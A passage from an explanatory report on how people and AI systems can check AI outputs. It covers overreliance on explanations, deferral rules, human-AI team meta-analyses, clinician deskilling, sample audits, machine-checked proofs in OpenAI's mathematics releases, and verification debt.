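| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. Arguments for both sides, which resemble a one-round debate, prevented much of this overreliance but also made people less accurate when ChatGPT was right. These figures imply that a single explanation gives more right answers overall than arguments for both sides if the AI is right more than 60% of the time, and more than the passages if it is right more than about 70% of the time. The manager may still prefer the passages if accepting a wrong claim would do far more harm than rejecting a right one.

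The two-sided explanations failed when the explanation for the wrong side contained a convincing made-up detail. One false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in history for wins. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim but repeated that he was third when arguing for it, and some participants believed the false ranking. A reader needs a table of baseball records, rather than more debate, to settle this.

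The explanations came from a 2023 model, so ChatGPT's 22% error rate is out of date. However, the 2026 experiment by Irons and colleagues found a similar pattern with tables of facts. People who read AI explanations missed more errors than people who read source passages. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise concludes from two studies that it is hard to help judges who have already seen an answer from a system they know is usually right.

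### When author and checker share a blind spot

A critic can't point out an error it shares. Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes, as the earlier results on correlated errors show, and a critic may be even more similar to the system it checks. McAleese and colleagues' CriticGPT, for example, started from the same trained model as ChatGPT. Both debaters in Carro and colleagues' study were copies of one model, so if that model was wrong about supersonic aircraft, the copy defending the truth might have argued badly.

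Tests of critics can miss this problem. McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on bugs that people had inserted and bugs that people had already found in ChatGPT's work. People knew about all of these bugs, so the tests can't show how often ChatGPT and CriticGPT share an error that no reviewer has noticed.

The manager can reduce this risk by using a critic from another company and giving it the trial reports. She can also test the critic on a few documents where a specialist has found the first system's own errors, which are more informative than planted ones.

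### Can AI checking replace human checking?

One argument for replacing human reviewers is the amount of work involved. If a health service produced 1,000 AI summaries a month and a reviewer spent 50 minutes on each, the reviews would take more than 800 hours. McAleese and colleagues argue that people already can't consistently evaluate AI output without help, and that models will keep improving while human intelligence will not.

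They can also point to measured accuracy. CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than paid reviewers did. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. *EvalAssist* (2025) cites a study in which AI and human ratings agreed more than 80% of the time. It also cites one in which AI evaluators missed half of the faults researchers had deliberately introduced, and it concludes that organisations need further safeguards before relying on such ratings. If most outputs are good, AI and human ratings can agree often even when the AI misses many of the faults.

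In the position paper *Position* (May 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues make the opposing case. They argue that if a model learned an error consistently in training, every answer it gives will repeat the error, and asking it to check itself will not reveal it. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that models often do worse after trying to correct their own reasoning, unless they receive outside information. They also argue that even if an AI system could check its outputs perfectly, high-stakes work would still need a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for using it.

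The argument about consistent errors is convincing for a model that only rereads its own answer. It is weaker for a checker that opens the trial report, compares the figures and repeats the calculation, because the report can contradict what the model learned. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from outside the models, though either a person or a program can look it up. People aren't necessarily better checkers, since CriticGPT caught more bugs than the people it was compared with.

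Accountability is separate from accuracy, since a signature alone is no evidence that the forecast is right. To accept responsibility in the sense Liu and colleagues intend, the manager has to understand what the systems checked and what they could not. Liu and colleagues also regard AI and human checking as complementary, with AI systems flagging doubtful outputs for people to review.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, develops a statistical version of this compromise. An AI judge rates every output, people rate a sample, and the human ratings are used to correct for the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge accepts 950 of 1,000 claims. A specialist checks a random sample of 100 from the full set and finds 87 right, but the judge had accepted 93 of the 100. The judge's acceptance rate was six percentage points too high in the sample, so a simple correction subtracts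 six points from its overall rate, lowering the estimated share of correct claims from 95% to 89%.

Kim also shows that people should rate more of the outputs for which the AI's ratings predict human ratings poorly. The manager could therefore have specialists check many of the claims about study design and only a few of the publication dates. She can use the corrected figure to estimate how many of the 1,000 claims are wrong, but she would still have to find them.

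## Which tasks should go to the person and which to the machine?

Up to now the manager has mostly had a finished AI output to judge. She can also change who does which part of the work, and there are four common ways to do so:

- The machine drafts and the person checks, as with her summary of the research. This can save a lot of time, but she reads the machine's answer before she has formed her own view.
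- The person drafts and the machine checks. The manager writes the summary from the trial reports, and an AI system looks for wrong figures and missing studies. She saves less time, but she knows the evidence and can dismiss a false alarm quickly.
- Both judge separately and then compare answers. Their disagreements show where to look more closely, but as Woods noted, this means doing the same job twice.
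- Each case goes to only one of them. Deferral means handing a case to the other party because it will probably do better.

With deferral, the final answer is always either the person's or the machine's. Ferrario and colleagues point out that exchanging information can also lead to an answer that neither had proposed. For example, a manager who expects 900 admissions might settle on 1,000 after seeing a system's forecast of 1,100.

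### The deferral rule

A case should go to whoever has the lower expected loss. Let h be the chance that the person gets the case wrong, m the chance that the machine does, L the loss from a wrong answer, and c the extra cost of the person's time. The case should go to the person when

h × L + c < m × L

Suppose a health service has to decide which of 1,000 patients qualify for home visits. A wrong decision costs €200 on average, and a nurse's review costs €10 per file. The machine is better than the nurse at routine files but worse at complicated ones.

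| | 800 routine files | 200 complicated files |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's error rate | 8% | 18% |
| Machine's error rate | 5% | 40% |
| Expected loss per file with the nurse | €26 | €46 |
| Expected loss per file with the machine | €10 | €80 |

If the nurse decides every file, she makes 100 errors and the total cost is €30,000. The machine alone makes 120 errors, at a cost of €24,000. If the machine takes the routine files and the nurse takes the complicated ones, they make 76 errors and the cost falls to €17,200.

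The nurse and the machine could instead judge every file separately. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 185 files, which a second nurse could examine. But they will also agree on about 18 wrong decisions that nobody looks at again, and the first nurse still has to read all 1,000 files.

Deferral depends on a good estimate of m, which the software often takes from the machine's stated confidence. If the machine is overconfident and reports 90% confidence on the complicated files but gets only 60% of them right, the software calculates an expected loss of €20 per file instead of €80. It leaves these files to the machine, and the total cost returns to €24,000. If the machine is underconfident and reports 80% on the routine files, the software calculates an expected loss of €40 per file and sends them all to the nurse, who then decides every file at a total cost of €30,000.

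The machine's confidence also has to be lower on the files it tends to get wrong, which good calibration alone does not ensure. In this example, a machine that reports 88% confidence on every file is perfectly calibrated, because it gets 880 of the 1,000 right. But the software then calculates a loss of €24 for every file, less than the nurse's €26 or €46, so the software never defers to the nurse.

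In learning to defer, developers train the routing rule on past cases instead of relying on stated confidence alone. They need the person's answer, the machine's answer and the right answer for each case. The health service could collect these for patient files by having a panel review a sample, but it may never have the right answers for savings forecasts.

### Do people and machines do better together?

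In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons between people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a normal distribution, a g of −0.23 means that a randomly chosen score from the combination beats one from the better party about 44% of the time.

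In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, human–AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did better (g = 0.19), but this gain was not significantly different from zero, and only about a tenth of the comparisons involved such tasks. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

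Who was better at the task mattered even more. The combination outperformed both people and AI alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks, with AI systems that were each right 73% of the time. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

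In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to overrule the machine. This would explain both results, and would also count against the common practice of letting a person make the final decision on tasks the machine does better. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate subtasks in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance.

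Most of these systems did not use generative AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Across 420 papers, people working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The intervals for 2024 and 2026 overlap, so the shortfall may not have grown.

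The finding therefore extends to generative AI, but it is less certain for the strongest models of late 2026. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review often takes months, so few can have tested those models. A stronger machine could well increase the shortfall in decision tasks, because it would more often outperform the person who makes the final decision.

The update also offers some support for dividing the work. Human–AI combinations performed better, relative to the better of the two working alone, when people and AI handled different subtasks (p = 0.031). Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. This may be because explanations lead people to accept more answers from an AI that is usually right. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory because experiments that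 divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

A combination can be the right choice even if it performs worse than the better of the person and the machine alone. If the law requires a nurse to make the decision, the health service can't use the machine alone, so the relevant comparison is with the nurse working without it. The averages also come from very different experiments, so they are a poor guide to any one task. Researchers could score every task in those experiments, so the averages may not apply to work whose results nobody can check.

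### Novelty and verifiability

If the manager has no error rates for a task, she can still ask how new it is and how easily a program could check the result. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) uses these two questions to sort tasks into four groups. It treats a task as a series of small decisions. The task's novelty, ν, is the share of those decisions for which the AI system can't reliably predict what the person wants. Its verifiability, v, is the degree to which software can check the result, from 0 to 1.

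One of Liang's formulas estimates the human effort per decision:

effort = ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

One unit is the effort of instructing the system on one new decision. The first term covers these instructions and shrinks when the system can test and correct its own work. The second covers the person's checking, and the last covers basic coordination. The table applies the formula to tasks with 1,000 decisions, of which 10% are new in routine tasks and 80% in novel ones. The value of v is 1 for tasks that software can check and 0 for the others.

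| Type of task | Liang's example | Health-service example | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, software can check it | Fixing an ordinary software bug | Adding up clinic visits | 40 |
| Routine, a person must check it | A standard report | The monthly report on waiting times | 170 |
| Novel, software can check it | A new algorithm with a set of tests | A new kind of nurse rota with fixed rules on hours and rest | 180 |
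| Novel, a person must check it | Product strategy | Deciding whether to fund home visits | 870 |

The AI system can do the first type of task almost alone. It can draft the waiting-times report, but somebody has to review it. For the rota, the manager has to set the rules because, as Liang notes, knowing whether an answer is correct does not mean knowing what the correct answer is. The system can then try one version after another until a program finds no violations. For the home visits, the manager has to do most of the thinking herself, but can give the system parts that are easier to check, such as the arithmetic.

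Liang chose the formula's numbers without measuring them, and they make checking look easy. If checking a decision took half as much effort as giving an instruction, instead of a twentieth, the waiting-times report would need 620 units of effort instead of 170. The manager's half-hour of checking per cited article suggests that the higher figure is often more realistic.

Liang also argues that a better AI system reduces the human effort per decision, but that a task twice as long still takes twice the effort unless the system needs no instructions, checks, corrections or help dividing the task. He acknowledges that this follows almost directly from his assumptions. A system that learned what the person wanted during the task could need less and less instruction, and effort would then grow more slowly than the length of the task.

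The scheme does not establish whether the person or the machine is more accurate. The deferral example shows why the complicated files on home-visit eligibility should go to the nurse, instead of all the decisions being treated as one routine task that a person must check.

### When the machine has to decide whether to check

Under deferral, the machine often has to decide when to involve a person. AI systems also increasingly work with other AI systems, and have to decide whether to accept a partner's work, test it or do the task themselves. Like people, they can rely too much on a partner or run checks that aren't worthwhile.

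Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven models on 324 simulated collaborations, each with three consecutive decisions. The instructions stated how the partners behaved and what each action cost, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at every step, taking later steps into account.

In 74 of the scenarios, the model could pay to test one of two partners before the work began, knowing that it might later be able to replace one of them. Paying for a test was the best choice in 42 scenarios, and skipping it was best in the other 32. Six of the seven models bought a total of 108 unnecessary tests. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32 scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26.

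Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 107 were of the partner that was not going to change. This choice has some logic, because what the model learns about that partner stays relevant, but the information was worth less than the fee. In 61 cases it was worth nothing, because no result could have improved the next decision.

In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 but reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046. GPT-5.6 Sol skipped the test, while the other six models ran it. Gemini's test succeeded and its later choices were the best available, so anyone who reviewed only the end of the work would not have noticed the waste.

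Claude Haiku 4.5 also skipped a worthwhile test in eight of the 42 scenarios, and Qwen3.8 27B did so in five. A model that tests often may therefore still miss useful tests.

A model can also learn about a partner by giving it work. In one scenario, two advisers each proposed a route. Reserving both routes had an expected immediate cost of 1.837, slightly less than the 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But a model that reserved both would learn only whether at least one route had worked, not which adviser was right. Relying on one adviser gave clearer information for later decisions and lowered the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. In 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off, Sol chose the better long-term option every time, Sonnet once and Haiku never.

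Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 314 of the 324 scenarios, so language models can handle such decisions when they know the rules. But a manager can rarely tell an AI system exactly how often her colleagues make mistakes or how much harm each mistake does. In a smaller test, Chu and Huang gave GPT-6 Luna the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence so far, but this did not reliably help. The model corrected four of its six errors and made three new ones.

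For the patient files, it would be safer for the health service to use measured error rates to set the threshold for asking a nurse than to let the model decide case by case.

### Do people who only check lose the skill to check?

The best division of work today may not stay the best if people lose skills they no longer practise. Bainbridge raised this concern about control rooms in 1983, and there is now some direct evidence of this in medicine.

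Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

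Before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate in unassisted examinations was 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. The later patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. Examinations with the AI found adenomas in 25.3%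 of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%, though this difference was not significant after adjustment. The AI may have made up for only part of a loss of skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, argue that doctors may be reallocating their skills rather than just losing them. A doctor who spends less effort looking for growths could spend more on examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do about each finding. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to determine whether the effect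 is real.

Later evidence is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
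|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, but neither group's results were significantly different after it was removed than before it was introduced. The study was too small to rule out a modest loss of skill, and some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors also gained experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss.

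The two studies may both be right. In Poland, the researchers measured doctors' unassisted work while the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas in Norway the doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after the AI is gone. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unassisted detection. That study took place at a single centre, and the research team included developers of the AI system.

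These studies measure how well doctors find growths themselves, not how well they judge a finished AI answer. But the skills overlap, because a doctor must be able to find a growth to notice that the AI missed it. The colonoscopy results are only indirect evidence about work like the manager's, where a person reviews an AI summary instead of reading the trials.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend practicing regularly with the AI switched off and measuring performance separately with and without it. The deferral example shows why such practice might matter. If the nurse's error rate on complicated files rose from 18% to 36%, her expected loss would be €82 per file, compared with €80 for the machine. The rule would then send every file to the machine, and she would get no practice.

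To prevent this, the health service could give her a tenth of the routine files, although the machine handles them better. Having her decide these 80 files instead of the machine would cost an extra €16 per file, or €1,280 in total. Each percentage point added to her error rate on the complicated files costs €400, so the practice is worthwhile if it prevents an increase of more than about three points.

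## How can joint work be arranged so that less is taken on trust?

Once the manager has decided who does which part of the work, she needs a routine for handling each output. Suppose she returns to the 40 articles behind her summary and has an AI system extract ten claims from each, such as where a trial took place, how many patients took part and how many of them went into hospital. She now has 400 claims for her review and no time to check them all. She could deal with them in seven steps:

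1. Sort the claims by how much harm an error would do and how easily she could undo it.
2. Write down in advance what evidence would confirm a claim.
3. Have the system supply each claim in a form that is quick to check.
4. Label each claim with its status, such as "unchecked" or "checked against the article".
5. Check a random sample.
6. Hold back the high-stakes claims until a named person has checked each one.
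7. Give the system more work or less, depending on the results.

The evidence for these steps is uneven, and the procedure as a whole is a proposal, not a tested method.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Sorting claims | The break-even rule, which is a calculation |
| Fixing the evidence in advance | Ordinary research practice |
| Checkable form | Experiments with source passages, and software that checks proofs |
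| Status labels | Proposals |
| Random sample | Probability theory, if the checker can recognise errors |
| Holding back high-stakes claims | Proposals, with indirect evidence that people may approve claims unread |
| Adjusting trust | Reasoning about track records |

### Sorting the claims and setting the rules

The manager's conclusion depends on six of the 40 articles. Someone has to read those six closely anyway, so she puts all 60 of their claims in the high-stakes group. The other 340 claims are mostly background, and an error in one would be embarrassing but would not change her recommendation.

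A claim can move between groups when its use changes. A figure good enough to start home visits may need another check before anyone uses it to close a hospital ward, because the loss L in the break-even rule is larger when nobody can undo the decision.

Next she writes down what would confirm each type of claim. For a claim about hospital admissions, she might require the article itself to give the same number for the same patients and period. An abstract or a second AI summary would not count. She also decides whether a reduction of 18% supports the words "about a fifth". If she set these rules after seeing the results, she would be tempted to count near misses as correct.

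### Quotations and code

For a claim taken from an article, the system should give the exact sentence and its page. A program can search the article for that sentence and detect an invented quotation within seconds. A person must still judge whether the sentence supports the claim. The page number lets them check the context, since a genuine sentence may describe someone else's trial, or the next sentence may limit it. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people given source passages caught about twice as many wrong entries as people given AI explanations.

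When the system makes a calculated claim, it should supply the data and the code. Suppose it reports that home visits reduced admissions by 20% on average across the six trials. A colleague can rerun the code and test it with figures whose answer she already knows. If 120 of 600 patients with visits and 150 of 600 without them went into hospital, the code should return a 20% reduction. If the two groups had the same number of admissions, it should return zero.

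Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. If the AI system writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both. For instance, both might count admissions instead of patients, although some patients were admitted twice. The manager can reduce this risk by working out the expected results herself.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Mathematicians have a stricter check. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and could not certify it as a whole. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it. Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013, is one tool for such checks. Once the theorem and every step of its proof are written in Lean, the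 program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones, using the same rules whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an unreleased model, in 722 manuscripts on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company also published versions of "many of the proofs" in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and will add more as it obtains them.

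Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's repository, that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but worries that some of the remaining proofs may contain serious errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, all three lacked Lean proofs. We would expect this pattern if Lean proofs helped prevent errors, but three cases are weak evidence. If errors were unrelated to Lean and 58% of the manuscripts lacked a Lean proof, all three would still come from that group about 20% of the time.

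Lean, a proof checker, verifies that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement matches what the author meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone wrote it in Lean and left out the requirement that the two numbers be prime, the proof would take one line, because any even number is the sum of two equal halves. Lean would accept this proof, but it wouldn't prove the conjecture.

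OpenAI's release had a related mismatch between papers and their Lean code. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a post about it from the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the post reports, around 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. The post adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Still, a reader who saw only that the paper had Lean code could easily have assumed that the code covered the full conjecture.

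The written argument can also differ from the one Lean checked. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The mismatch may not affect the theorem. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). But a mathematician who studies the paper is studying an argument that Lean never checked.

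Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical texts is, in general, harder than problems that no computer can solve. No program can therefore guarantee a faithful translation of every text, but a mathematician can still compare one formal statement with one theorem, which is often much less work than reading the proof. OpenAI's best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. The paper has 199 pages, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the formal statement takes up nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. They also noted, four days after the release, that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

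Writing a proof in Lean can take a lot of work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives the example of an OpenAI model's 18-page proof, which needed 1.2 million lines of Lean code. The paper could cite an earlier result, but Lean's library did not include it, so the Lean version had to prove it from first principles.

The manager can't use Lean to show that home visits prevent admissions, because that depends on what happens to patients. At most, she could use it to confirm that a savings figure follows from the numbers she put in.

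### Auditing a random sample

The manager can check a random sample of the 340 background claims to estimate a limit on the error rate for the whole set. If 5% of the claims are wrong, the probability that 59 random claims are all right is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The smallest sample that brings this probability below 5% is 59. So if she checks 59 claims and finds no error, she can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, meaning that a batch with an error rate of 5% or more would pass this test less than one time in 20.

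To show that the error rate is below p, she needs an error-free sample of at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) claims. The last column assumes she takes three minutes to look up each quoted sentence.

| Error rate below | Claims to check, all correct | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1.5 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 3 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 7.5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |

These sample sizes work for any batch. Slightly fewer checks are enough for a small batch, because the sample covers a larger share of it. For 340 claims and a 5% limit, she needs 54 checks.

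A good system will often fail a test that allows no errors. If 2% of the claims are wrong, about 70% of samples of 59 contain at least one error. If a reviewer finds one error in the sample, she can say only that the error rate is below 7.8%, and with two errors, below 10.3%. She should decide beforehand which of these limits she can accept. If she drew a new sample each time she found an error, a batch with 5% errors would have about a 14% chance of passing within three attempts.

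Some guidelines recommend checking a fixed percentage instead. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a course at Lehigh University that teaches students to check every reference a general-purpose language model generates. For data that a specialised tool extracts directly from papers, Gogovi considers checking 25% of the items, drawn from each category, sufficient for most research purposes. The course did not test this advice. Students reported much more confidence in detecting hallucinations after the course, but this does not show that they detected more of them.

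Checking a fixed percentage of claims gives very different assurance for batches of different sizes. If a manager checks a random quarter of the claims and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that at most nine claims are wrong in a batch of 40, and at most ten in a batch of 400 or 4,000. Nine wrong claims would be 23% of the batch of 40, while ten would be only 0.25% of the batch of 4,000. She should therefore choose the error rate she can accept and calculate the sample size from that.

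The audit doesn't show her which unchecked claims are wrong. Even if all 59 sampled claims are correct, as many as 16 of the 340 could be wrong. This is acceptable for background claims, but it is why she checks all 60 high-stakes claims instead of a sample.

### Known-answer items

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error she looks at. If she catches only a share D of them, a clean sample of 59 shows only that the error rate is below about 5% divided by D. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with source passages caught an estimated 24 of 30 errors, or 80%, which would raise the limit to about 6%. People with AI explanations caught 12 of 30, which would raise it to about 12%.

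The manager can estimate D, the share of errors the auditor catches, by having a colleague plant known errors. The colleague alters 30 correct claims, keeps a list of them and mixes them with the 59 that the auditor has to check. If the auditor catches 24, the best estimate of D is 80%, with a plausible range of about 61% to 92%. The colleague must then remove all 30 so that none end up in the review. The planted errors, like those Yin and colleagues proposed, have to resemble the ones the system really makes, because an auditor who catches every changed digit may still miss a quotation taken out of context.

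If the auditor can't recognise a type of error, D is zero for that type and no sample is large enough to reveal it. Suppose the AI system claims that home visits caused a fall in admissions and quotes the article correctly, but the comparison group was sicker from the start. A manager without statistical training would find the quotation on the right page and pass the claim. To check for such misses, she can have a statistician recheck 20 of the claims she passed.

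Known-answer items can also test the AI system. If specialists have already extracted the data from 20 articles by hand, the manager can have the system process the same articles and compare the results. She should keep the specialists' answers private, because a later model might be trained on them if they were posted online.

### Widening and narrowing trust

If the system passes three audits of 59 claims each without an error, the manager can be 95% confident, based on 177 checks, that the error rate is below 1.7%. She could then check fewer claims in the next batch, or let the system extract claims from more articles. If several errors turn up, she goes back to larger samples. She should keep separate records for different types of claim, since a good record on trial locations is little evidence of accuracy on effect sizes.

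The record has to include failures. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems, so the 372 problems in the release are about 9% of those it attempted. Leech and colleagues say OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372, and special cases of another 27%. According to Infobae, Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model could not solve. The manager should also count the articles from which the system extracted nothing or on which it stopped halfway.

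After a model update, the error record has to start over, because the earlier results came from a different system. Suppose the old model made six errors in 590 checked claims, or 1%, and the new model makes four in its first 59, or nearly 7%. At the old error rate, four or more errors in 59 claims would occur only about 0.3% of the time. If the manager combines the two records, she gets ten errors in 649 claims, or 1.5%, which obscures the difference.

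The old record can still help her decide where to look first. The quickest way to start a new one is to run the new model on the 20 articles with known answers. Changed instructions or a new kind of article can affect accuracy just as an update can, so she should record the instructions, the kind of article and the model's version next to each result.

### Verification debt and decision gates

Some claims will remain unchecked when the manager needs them. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026), a commentary on research with AI, argues that an unchecked idea does no harm as long as everyone can see that it is provisional, and that verification debt begins when somebody builds on it. If the manager uses an unchecked claim of a one-fifth reduction to forecast 1,000 prevented admissions, then bases the budget on that forecast and staffing on the budget, all three depend on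 the one unchecked claim.

One paper in OpenAI's release, for example, addresses Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the paper's proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed. If either result is wrong, the proof fails until someone finds a way to do without it.

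Celik and Al-Hashimi propose a shared map of the project to track this debt. It links questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes with arrows, and records whether a person or an AI system contributed each item, who has checked it and when. If the statistician later finds that home visits prevent only a tenth of admissions, the manager can follow the arrows to the forecast, budget and staffing plan. The map also helps her notice when claims support each other in a circle. For example, a page on the region's website may seem to confirm the AI summary when somebody wrote the page from an earlier version of that summary.

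The map has decision gates at important points. Work may continue only after someone has checked the claims it depends on, or after an accountable person has explicitly accepted the remaining debt. If a claim lies outside the researcher's field, the gate stays closed until a reviewer with the right expertise has examined it. In the manager's case, the statistician would read the six key articles and check their 60 claims. This and the sample of 59 would take six hours in total, compared with 20 hours for reading all 40 articles.

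Gates can have drawbacks besides delay. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework underlying particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is holding back the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced it is correct. This protects other people from relying on a wrong proof, but it also prevents outside mathematicians from looking for mistakes. For a less sensitive claim, releasing the work with a clear label may be better.

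Labels can help only if they are specific. OpenAI released ten mathematical results in August 2026 and wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff had helped to formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. It described the October manuscripts as raw research data, according to Infobae, and acknowledged that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. Readers should treat the two collections differently, even though both came from the same company. OpenAI also promised to record each correction as a new version and keep the old ones public, so anyone who relied on an earlier version can see what changed.

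### Can people click through the gates?

Celik and Al-Hashimi describe their framework as a set of testable propositions and want studies to compare it with ordinary AI-assisted work. They also warn that "a recorded check may conceal superficial examination."

Three studies give reason to take this warning seriously. About a third of the people who tried CoSLR, the system with mandatory checkpoints, reported high trust in its unchecked summaries, and most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a link. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. These findings suggest that some people would approve a claim at a gate without reading it, though none of them measures how often this happens.

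Suppose six of the 60 high-stakes claims are wrong and the statistician catches 80% of the errors in the claims he reads. He should find about five if he reads every claim, but only two or three if he is short of time and approves half of them unread. The map will show 60 checked claims either way, and the manager may trust the remaining wrong claims more than she did before they were marked as checked.

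She can make it harder for the statistician to approve figures without checking them by asking him for a result instead of an approval. He could receive the article and an empty box, enter the number of admissions in each group, and only then see the AI system's figures. If the figures differ, they both look at the article again. He can't fill in the box without looking something up, although he could still ask another AI system for the number. Including a few articles with known answers would show whether he is reading them. The ideas in this design have some evidence behind them, but the combination is untested.

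### Storing what people have validated

The statistician's work would be more useful if the next person could reuse it. Liu and colleagues propose storing validated claims as "Knowledge Objects". Each object contains a claim or procedure, the evidence or reasoning behind it, its scope and limits, and a record of who validated it. They intend this mainly for practical knowledge that an AI system has absorbed from its training data but that nobody has written down.

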